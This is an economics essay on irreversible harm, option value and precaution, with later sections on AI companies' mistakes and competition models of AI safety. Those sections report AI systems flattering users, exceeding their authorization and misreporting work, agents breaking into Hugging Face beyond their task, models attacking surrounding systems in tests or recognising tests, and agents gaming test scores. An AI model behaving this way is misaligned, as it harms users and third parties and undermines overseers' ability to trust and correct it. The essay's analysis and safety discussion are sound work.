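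Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two values were equivalent, but later work showed that they differ. As Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains, the quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the owner waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures what he gains overall from being able to wait. The figures for the valley fit together like this:

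2 = 6 + 1 − 5

The 6 is the quasi-option value. The 1 is what the owner gains from being able to develop next period, even without learning, compared with preserving the valley forever (16 − 15). The 5 is what he gives up by not developing now, compared with preserving it forever (20 − 15).

Either method, used correctly, leads the owner to wait. The smaller figure is also the most he should pay for the test, since without the test he would develop now and earn $20 million. The OECD calls this smaller figure the "quasi-option value", so two reports on the same valley could correctly give different quasi-option values.

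### When the precaution can't be undone either

Precautions often cost money that nobody can get back. Suppose the paint maker's waste has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, and a treatment plant costs $10 million and has no other use. Untreated, harmful waste would do $2 million of damage this year and $30 million in later years. Counting everyone's losses, building the plant now is better than never building it, because it costs less than the $12.8 million of expected damage.

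But if a study will settle the question within a year, waiting is even better. Waiting carries a 40 percent chance of suffering $2 million of damage and then paying for the plant, for an average cost of $4.8 million. The same reasoning that justified protecting the valley therefore justifies delaying protection of the river.

The answer changes again if a year of waste could kill the last of the fish. If people value that loss at $20 million, the first-year damage rises from $2 million to $20 million. Waiting then costs $12 million on average, so the firm should build now. The break-even point is a first-year loss of $15 million.

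Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, analyse this conflict for pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases. Both the pollution and the investment in equipment to reduce it last a long time. They report that Pindyck found more uncertainty about the future cost of pollution to be a reason to delay that investment. In their own model, which has uncertainty about how much of the pollutant will build up, a little uncertainty has no simple effect, but a lot makes it best to cut emissions immediately.

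Ordinary people seem to value waiting too. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To them, a year to learn more before committing was worth more than 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement.

### Preserve it unless the cost is too high

All these calculations need a probability and a value for what might be lost, and nobody can supply either for most obscure species. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard, which needs less information. Under this rule, people should keep a species or other living resource above the level at which recovery becomes impractical. The economist Richard Bishop later added an exception for cases where the cost to society is unacceptably high.

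The safe minimum standard shifts the burden of proof to the dam's supporters, who have to show that doing without the dam would be intolerable. In an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the fish's defenders would have to show that the fish is worth more than the dam. The supporters' claim is easier to investigate, because engineers can estimate the cost of moving a dam much better than anyone can estimate the value of an unstudied fish.

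One objection is that the decision depends entirely on which costs someone considers "unacceptable." In the valley, preservation could cost the owner as much as $14 million if the plant turns out to be useless. Two people could both follow the rule, yet one would preserve the valley because he found that cost acceptable and the other would develop it because he did not. Officials who would spend $50 million to save a species but not $60 million have also put a rough price on it, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Bishop accepted that economics alone could not set the limit on acceptable costs.

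The level of caution can depend heavily on who sets it, as the Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows. The nearly finished dam threatened a small fish, the snail darter, and the Supreme Court stopped the project in 1978. Congress then created a committee that could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam was not worth finishing even on economic grounds. Congress exempted it anyway in 1979. The snail darter survived in rivers where biologists had moved it and in others where they later found it.

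I think the rule is still a useful starting point when a species' value is unknown and the cost of saving it is small.

### Does time teach, or does use?

The valley's owner could learn about the plant without disturbing the valley. Fisher and Hanemann call this assumption very important, and it is the main point on which two economic models of new technology differ.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence about a new technology arrives with time, however many people use it. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be harmful, some industries can't switch back. In their main example, the chance of harm starts at 20 percent, any harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the industries using the new technology then can't switch back. After 20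 years without harm, the chance that it is still to come is about 8 percent, and after 40 years about 3 percent.

It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

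In this example, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage is large and grows along with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, so if damage starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent annually, all future damage counts as $71 today. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the total is $500. The very long delay depends heavily on the assumption that the damage keeps growing forever. When the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

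In this model, firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too fast. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the riskiest industries until there is more evidence that it is safe.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when people use a technology. In his model, wider use makes people more likely to notice any harm. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 3 if the technology is harmful. Using it at half scale gives a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm before the second period. The table shows the best scale of use in the first period, without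 discounting.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | If use teaches nothing | If use teaches and people can stop | If use teaches but people can't undo what they have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 58% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |
| 55% | None | None | None |

In the second row, full use loses 0.05 on average in the first period. But the technology has a 65 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the trial is well worth the expected loss if people can stop. If they can't, a partial trial is best. In this example, the chance to learn makes a mild pessimist more willing to try the technology, although irreversibility makes an optimist more careful.

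Neither assumption fits every technology. As Gans notes, regulators already test medicines before sale, but a new social media algorithm may seem harmless until it has changed how millions of people behave. His argument also requires people to notice the harm while they can still respond, so it doesn't support a trial that might kill everyone who could learn from it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning, including side effects that appear only after enough time has passed. It recommends a speed limit, which caps how far a firm may expand a technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it cares less about the harm or gains more from success, so if it wants to go slower than the cap, the regulator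 should let it. The model doesn't determine how high the cap should be in practice, or who should enforce it.

### What forbidden trials would have taught

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for trials in *Searching for Safety* (1988), objecting to rules that forbid people to try something new until they can prove it will do no harm. He argued that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so banning risky trials also prevents discoveries that would have improved safety.

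Suppose a new medicine has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 people a year and a 10 percent chance of not working and killing 2,000 people before doctors notice. On average, banning it for a year while researchers check would lead to 900 deaths and prevent at most 200. The deaths are irreversible either way, but those caused by the medicine would be much easier to see, because nobody can name the patients a banned medicine would have saved.

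Wildavsky's argument is strongest where mistakes are small and quickly noticed. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected that nuclear power doesn't meet these conditions, because one mistake could be enormous and its effects might take decades to appear. Wildavsky was right that caution harms people too, but that doesn't make every trial worth the risk. If the medicine had the same 10 percent chance of killing 20,000 people, the one-year ban could save up to 2,000 lives on average, more than twice the number of deaths it would cause.

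### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

Some people argue that the benefits of a technology could be large enough to justify even a risk of human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examines this with a model in which AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

v < g ÷ δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. A year's consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

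If the yearly risk is 1 percent, g ÷ δ is 10, and people should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v rises so slowly that people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. But at a yearly risk of 2 percent, g ÷ δ is only 5, which is already below v, so they should stop at once.

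The first answer changes sharply if extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. Suppose doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar by three-quarters instead of by half. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a total risk of 4 percent. On this assumption, even unlimited wealth could raise well-being by at most a sixth, so a single gamble for it would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven.

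Longer lives could justify more risk than higher consumption would, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes, people might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction.

He says his risk figures are completely made up and uses them to show how the answer depends on the assumptions. The simple model also leaves out the chance to learn more about the risk. If a few years of research could show whether the risk was 1 percent or 2 percent, waiting for the result might be worth a great deal, for the same reason that the valley's owner should wait for the test.

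### Questions for sorting a harm

How much caution a harm deserves depends on whether anyone can undo it, who could do so, how soon and at what cost. It also depends on what waiting would teach. The answers for the paint maker differ a good deal:

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | By whom, how soon and at what cost? | What would waiting teach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint flakes off walls | Yes | Any painter, within days, for the price of repainting | Little that a test wall wouldn't |
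| Waste kills fish that also live elsewhere | Mostly | A wildlife agency, over several years, at moderate cost | Whether the waste is poisonous |
| Waste kills the last of a species | No | Nobody, at any price | Whether the waste is poisonous, if someone tests it first |
| The firm builds a treatment plant it didn't need | No | Nobody can recover the $10 million | Whether the plant is needed |

If the repair depends on money from the firm that caused the harm, a bond can secure that money beforehand. The speed of recovery also matters, because a river that recovers in fifty years is little help to people who fish there now.

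When others can repair a harm quickly and cheaply, it usually makes sense to let firms try things and pay for their mistakes. When nobody can repair the harm, but research could reveal the danger beforehand, it is often worth waiting, provided somebody does the research. If only use can reveal the danger, a small trial may still be reasonable if enough would survive its failure, as with a trial in one of a hundred rivers that contain the same fish.

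## Which AI companies' mistakes have been corrected, and which cannot be undone?

AI companies often try out a new model on millions of people and fix its mistakes afterwards. This is sensible for many mistakes, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user in about a day. But some mistakes have had effects that no later version could reverse.

### The update that users liked

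On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

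Customers helped cause this mistake as well as correct it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In a small trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users and AI experts then complained widely in public that the chatbot was praising almost any idea.

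OpenAI reversed the flattering update before lost subscriptions could have forced it to. It was responding to complaints, and perhaps to the fear of losing customers later. If the company had looked only at user ratings, it might have kept the update.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials looked good. The rollback couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The number who made a decision they couldn't take back is unknown, but at a hypothetical rate of one in a million it would be 500.

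### A model that customers never saw

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive.

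Customers never had this model, so they couldn't have punished OpenAI for it. But they might well have disliked it, since an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. Sunil (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* that Jain described a trade-off between getting a model to keep going when a task gets difficult and keeping it from doing things nobody authorized. Even a company that cared only about its customers would have to find that balance.

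OpenAI also had an internal rule that a model must pass an alignment test (a check of whether it acts as people intend) or risk being blocked even from use inside the company, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model. OpenAI may also have feared courts and investors. Its agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. All these motives favored the same decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

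OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling the model. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it were behind its rivals and had nothing else to sell. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Kate Devlin of King's College London told reporters that companies, rather than regulators, still decide which models are safe.

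### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters. In early 2024 a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of the chatbots. KEYT reports that his mother sued in October 2024, alleging that the company lacked proper safeguards. Other families also sued.

About a year after the first lawsuit, and some 20 months after Setzer's death, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It made the change under pressure from regulators (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the company and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's two founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits. The court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

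Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that Disney agreed to buy some of its assets. In early December the company announced that another buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, pending court approval.

The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI went bankrupt. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A more profitable company might have survived the same lawsuits, as Boeing survived much larger penalties. Departing customers don't seem to have been the main cause, since the same filing describes the user base as large and engaged. The attachment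 that alarmed the families may have helped keep other users coming back.

The product will probably outlive the company because it has a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) had warned that the platform would close without a suitable offer. The company says that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the new owners. Other chatbot companies have learned that such lawsuits can be expensive, but settlements leave them without a court ruling on what the law requires. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects much more litigation.

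The ban on open-ended chats may protect other children, and a settlement can pay the families. Neither can bring back the children who died.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, because it did not come from anything Hugging Face had bought from OpenAI.

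OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It did not restart one large training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also deactivated one of the models involved, Fortune (2026) reports. The break-in was one reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early signs that Astra, then in development, might be exceptionally capable at hacking.

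A delay can hurt a company when a rival keeps working, and Axios reported that Anthropic had just said it saw no need to slow down. But it is hard to find customers who left, and any losses were too small to stop OpenAI's growth. The company counted 1.2 billion weekly users of its products in late September, while ChatGPT alone had just over 800 million a year earlier.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court could order the company to pay or to change how it works, or the state could lose. On the same day, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced that four outside organizations would examine its safety work from inside the company. Such agreements take time to negotiate, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have caused them.

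Hugging Face can repair its systems, and OpenAI can pay for the repairs. But if any private information leaked, nobody can make it secret again.

### Do buyers punish models that guess?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for AI models. To calculate it, the firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and finds the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rates below were published in October and November 2026. The last column shows how fast each company was growing.

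| Model | Hallucination rate | The company's growth over about a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | Weekly users up by about half |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | Quarterly revenue up twelvefold |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | Gemini app's monthly users up by about half |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | Same app |

If buyers were strongly avoiding models that guess, Google should have been growing faster than the other two. The growth figures don't show this, but they are a poor test because they come from the companies themselves, measure different things, and mostly cover the period before these models went on sale. Google can also promote Gemini to people who already use its other products.

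Buyers may also have good reasons to choose a model that guesses. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 percent of the rest, giving 18 wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10 percent of the rest, giving 6 wrong answers. A programmer who can test every answer might prefer the first model, while a nurse checking a dose might prefer the second.

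Buyers are least likely to punish a wrong answer when they never find out about it. Paint that looks fine on the day of sale poses the same problem, and published test results help only if buyers read them. Companies don't always lose business even after very public failures. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* reproduces a July 2025 headline about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, winning a US Defense Department contract while a version of its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. The department had presumably been considering the contract for some time before that.

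### What nobody can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it controlled every copy. It would have lost that control if it had published the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or pass it on.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with public weights because, as its chief executive said in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Strangers would be able to retrain the model to be dangerous, so before OpenAI released it in August, its researchers retrained a copy to make it as dangerous as they could. The delay was valuable for the same reason as the valley owner's wait for the drug test, since OpenAI could still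 have cancelled the release if the results had been bad.

A published model stays available until its last copy is deleted. Suppose 10,000 people download a model, its developer then discovers a serious danger, and 99.9 percent of the people who downloaded it delete their copies. Ten people still have the model, and any of them can make 10,000 more copies.

The danger of publishing a model that nobody can recall depends on what the model can do. An old, unreliable one is mostly harmless. Publication also has lasting benefits. Researchers can study the model and find its flaws, and small firms can build on it without worrying that the developer will withdraw it or raise the price. But the developer has to judge the dangers before release, including those that only appear when somebody finds a new way to use the model.

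If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer loses control of them just as permanently, perhaps without knowing it. A developer has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft because the weights are among its most valuable property. OpenAI's safety overview, for example, says the company encrypts saved copies of Astra. But a developer's own loss from theft can be much smaller than the harm a thief might do with the model. Paying a thief to delete the weights doesn't help much, because nobody can prove that no copies remain.

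Disclosing a way to attack computers is partly reversible. People can't unlearn the method, but they can fix the software so that the attack no longer works. During testing, Astra found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about, and OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws to them. Publishing a method does less harm after most computers have been fixed. If a million computers have a flaw and half of those still vulnerable install the fix each week, fewer than 1,000 are vulnerable after ten weeks, whereas publishing the method on the first day would expose all million.

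Repairs can't protect information that has already leaked. If someone discloses a way to break an encryption method, people can switch to another one for future messages, but anyone who recorded their old messages can still decrypt them.

### Will there be another attempt?

After each of these mistakes, the companies that survived could try again. People who study AI disagree about whether that will remain true.

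The economist Robin Hanson has argued since a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI will probably improve through many small advances at many competing organizations. No single system would then get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. In his 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he doubts that an AI could surpass all its rivals and develop dangerous aims without the people testing and monitoring it noticing. If he is right, an AI that harms people is mainly a bad product. Its owner loses customers and lawsuits, and other companies learn from the failure.

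Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have a different reason to expect time to correct mistakes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what models can do. They call for reform rather than assuming that existing institutions will manage, and they describe society's resilience to harm as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

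Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares can accept that ordinary mistakes get corrected. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about the first AI powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but a weaker system might behave well only because it couldn't get away with behaving badly. They argue that if the methods that worked on weaker systems fail on the stronger one, nobody will survive to improve them. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

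They also believe that the first attempt would almost certainly fail with anything like present methods. This is a separate and much stronger claim, because someone could agree that there will be no second attempt and still think the first has a good chance of success.

Both sides accept that extinction is permanent and that companies often fix small mistakes. They disagree about whether failures that people survive will teach them enough, soon enough, to prevent one that they wouldn't survive. Suppose the first AI able to resist correction would have a 50 percent chance of causing disaster if people had learned nothing beforehand, and that nine lesser failures come first. If the lessons from each failure halve the risk, the final risk is about 0.1 percent. If they cut it by a tenth each time, the final risk is about 19 percent. If the lessons don't apply to the stronger system, the risk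 is still 50 percent.

Tests of OpenAI's models suggest that good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next. After the break-in, the company built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short in a different test, of whether it stayed within its authorization. Because the tests differed, the results don't prove that the earlier improvement disappeared.

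Hanson's side could reply that OpenAI caught the problem before customers had the model, which is how correction should work. This reply assumes that the tests are reliable, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. A model that can tell the difference could pass a test and still misbehave later.

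None of these models could prevent its developer from switching it off, so we can't tell from their record what would happen with one that could. Evidence from weaker systems would be a better guide to such a model if fixes kept working in each new model without extra work, and if abilities grew in small steps at several companies at once. It would be a worse guide if one company used AI to speed up its own research and moved far ahead of the others within a few months, because there would be few smaller failures to learn from and little time to study them.

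## Does competition make AI developers more careful?

Economists have recently built several models of how competition affects AI safety, and their results differ. Rivals spend more on safety to win customers in some models, but spend less so that they can finish first in others. The result depends largely on who pays for the harm and whether anyone can repair it. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions rather than measurements of real AI companies, so the models are much better for explaining how an incentive works than for estimating how strong it is.

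### When the buyer pays for the mistake

Competition helps most when the firms that buy an AI model also bear the losses from its mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of several travel agencies that use one developer's model to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the developer pays nothing. Each agency can make its own chatbot safer with extra training, and the developer can make the underlying model safer for all of them.

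An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It gains much more than the industry as a whole, because its rivals lose those customers. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximize their joint profit. For five agencies whose trips score 0.8 for similarity, where 1 means identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given reduction in accidents is worth 3.7 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry.

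But more agencies don't always bring more safety. Each one sells less in a crowded market, so an improvement saves it less money. If doubling safety training halves avoidable accidents, an agency in a market of ten will want 38 percent less training than one in a market of two.

The developer has more incentive to invest in training when it serves more agencies, because one round of training benefits them all, but it may still invest too little. Suppose extra training would cost the developer $700,000 and save ten agencies $100,000 each. If the developer can recover only half of the savings through higher fees, it collects $500,000 and loses $200,000. The agencies would gain by paying for the training together, but each one bargains with the developer separately.

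Tsoy compares the agencies' spending with the amount that would maximize the industry's profit, so spending "too much" by that standard may still be too little for the customers who get bad advice. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, demand for safety and security varies between AI companies' markets, depending on what customers have to lose. One of the four markets it lists is the companies' own use of their models, where there is no outside buyer to demand safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

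### When the developer can withdraw the product

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a new product now or test it first. Any harm from the product falls partly on outsiders but stops when the developer withdraws it. A release soon shows whether the product is safe, while a test may be less reliable.

Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. In the first year, a safe product earns $6 million and an unsafe one costs its maker $42 million in liability, so an early release loses $3.6 million on average. The release would show whether the product is safe, but a reliable test would show this for free. Two firms acting together would certainly test.

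But suppose a firm that releases its product a year before its rival gets $15 million of the second year's $20 million market, instead of half. If the products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe, the head start brings an extra $5 million 80 percent of the time, or $4 million on average, which is more than the expected loss. Both firms therefore release early, neither gets a head start, and each ends up $3.6 million worse off than if both had tested.

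If the products' flaws are unrelated, both are safe only 64 percent of the time. A firm whose rival's product fails gets the whole market anyway, so the head start is worth only $3.2 million on average, and both firms test. The race in this example therefore depends on the products being similar, and many AI products share the same few underlying models.

Competition can also make firms too cautious. If tests are unreliable and the products are alike, each firm may wait for another to release first and reveal the danger. Too few firms then try the technology early, even if the only goal is to maximize their combined profit.

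Choi and colleagues also find that a firm can be too cautious if it has to pay for all the harm it does. Suppose a monopoly's customers gain $2 for every dollar of its profit. The monopoly then gets only a third of the total benefit, so its incentives match society's if it also pays for a third of any harm.

All of this depends on the harm ending when the firm withdraws the product. That was broadly true of the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it wouldn't be for a model with published weights.

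### When AI agents work for a test score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices would limit how much AI agents use their owners' computing power for things the owners don't want. For example, a software firm might give an agent computing power to write good programs, and the agent might use some of it to pass performance tests without improving the programs.

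The agent in the model pursues both the firm's profit and its own test score. Its owner knows this but can't directly control how it uses the computing power. The agent keeps diverting computing power until one more unit would add as much to profit as to the score:

m × γY ÷ a = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

Here a is the computing power that does useful work and b is the amount the agent diverts. Y is output, and γ measures how strongly output depends on useful computing. m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep, and ψ and b₀ describe how much diverted computing adds to the score.

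Falling wages limit how much computing the agents divert. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers at the old wage. Wages fall until all the engineers have jobs. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return some of the computing they diverted. In the formula, γY ÷ a rises as a falls.

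A shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster, such as an attack that spreads from one firm's systems to many others. The disaster would destroy income throughout the economy but would not change the agents' test scores. As total diversion rises, firms expect to keep less of their profit, so m falls and useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score.

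An equilibrium is a situation in which everyone's expectations turn out to be correct and nobody gains by changing course alone. One of Pinter's examples has three:

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that agents divert | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a shared disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Output from one more unit of useful computing | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.02 |

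The middle outcome is unstable, because small errors in agents' expectations grow until the economy reaches one of the other two. With high diversion, useful computing is five times as productive as with low diversion, but firms expect to lose nearly all of the income from it. The same economy could end up in either state. Because this example assumes a disaster that destroys 99 percent of income, it shows that two stable outcomes are possible, but not that they are likely.

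To find more plausible numbers, Pinter asked four AI models to estimate the main quantities for 10,000 imaginary software firms, and collected twelve sets of answers. Each set's central estimates gave a single equilibrium. Across these equilibria, agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of computing power, and the chance of a disaster is at most 1.3 percent.

These results deserve very little weight. The AI models had mostly been asked how much agents would divert without shared risk, and they gave low figures, so low diversion is largely an input to the calculation, as Pinter acknowledges. The calculation adds only that shared risk raises diversion by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The twelve answers are also guesses from systems that may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between twelve independent measurements.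 Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios had disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent, and Pinter could get three equilibria by combining unfavourable values from within one answer's ranges.

In the basic model, competing firms also tend to install too much AI, because each has too little effect on wages or the shared risk to take that effect into account. In one example, society would be best off with 14 percent less computing power than the firms choose. Moving a little money from computing power to checking the agents' work also helps. But with two industries, expanding AI in one can reduce diversion in the other, so a tax on AI in the wrong industry can do harm.

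An economy can recover from a disaster of this kind if enough of it survives. In a version of the model where people save and reinvest, a disaster that destroys a fifth of income leaves less computing power for the next period. Useful computing is then scarcer, agents divert less, and the risk of another disaster falls from 4.9 to 3.0 percent. The risk rises again as savings rebuild the stock of computing power.

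### Wouldn't a catastrophe ruin the developers too?

The paint maker's owners could live comfortably without the fish, but an AI developer's owners couldn't escape human extinction. Some people therefore doubt that externalities explain much of the danger. They argue that developers would slow down to save themselves if they understood the risk, so if they don't slow down, it must be because nobody can predict well what advanced AI will do.

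Sharing the danger gives developers some reason for care, but it doesn't make them count everyone else's losses. Suppose 1,000 owners and employees control a developer, and each values their own life at $10 million (40 years at Jones's figure of $250,000 a year). An extra 1 percent risk of extinction costs the group $100 million. If taking that risk raises their chance of winning a $100 billion prize by ten percentage points, their expected gain is about $10 billion. At the same value per life, the risk costs the world's 8 billion people $800 trillion.

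That comparison is crude, because people who accept a small risk for money might refuse a large one at any price. Many developers also care about strangers. But the gap between $100 million and $800 trillion is so wide that both effects could be large without closing it.

Rivals make the problem worse, because a developer that stays out of the race still faces the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

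A made-up case helps to explain why. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to whichever firm builds it safely first, and there is a 30 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe, which would cost every firm the equivalent of $300 billion. For the winner, building AGI is then worth

(0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 300) = −$20 billion

A firm that stays out while its rivals continue still loses $90 billion on average. If it joins the race with a one-in-five chance of winning, its average loss falls to $76 billion. Joining makes sense even if it adds to the danger, as long as the chance of catastrophe stays below about 34 percent. But all the firms would be better off if none raced.

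In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says the heads of AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. He says such calls need not be acts of public-minded restraint.

In the model, restrictions don't always make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. With many firms, it raises the risk. Firms may also slow down if a rival convinces them that it will go slowly, or if a government project puts safety first.

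### Is it the prize or the danger to others?

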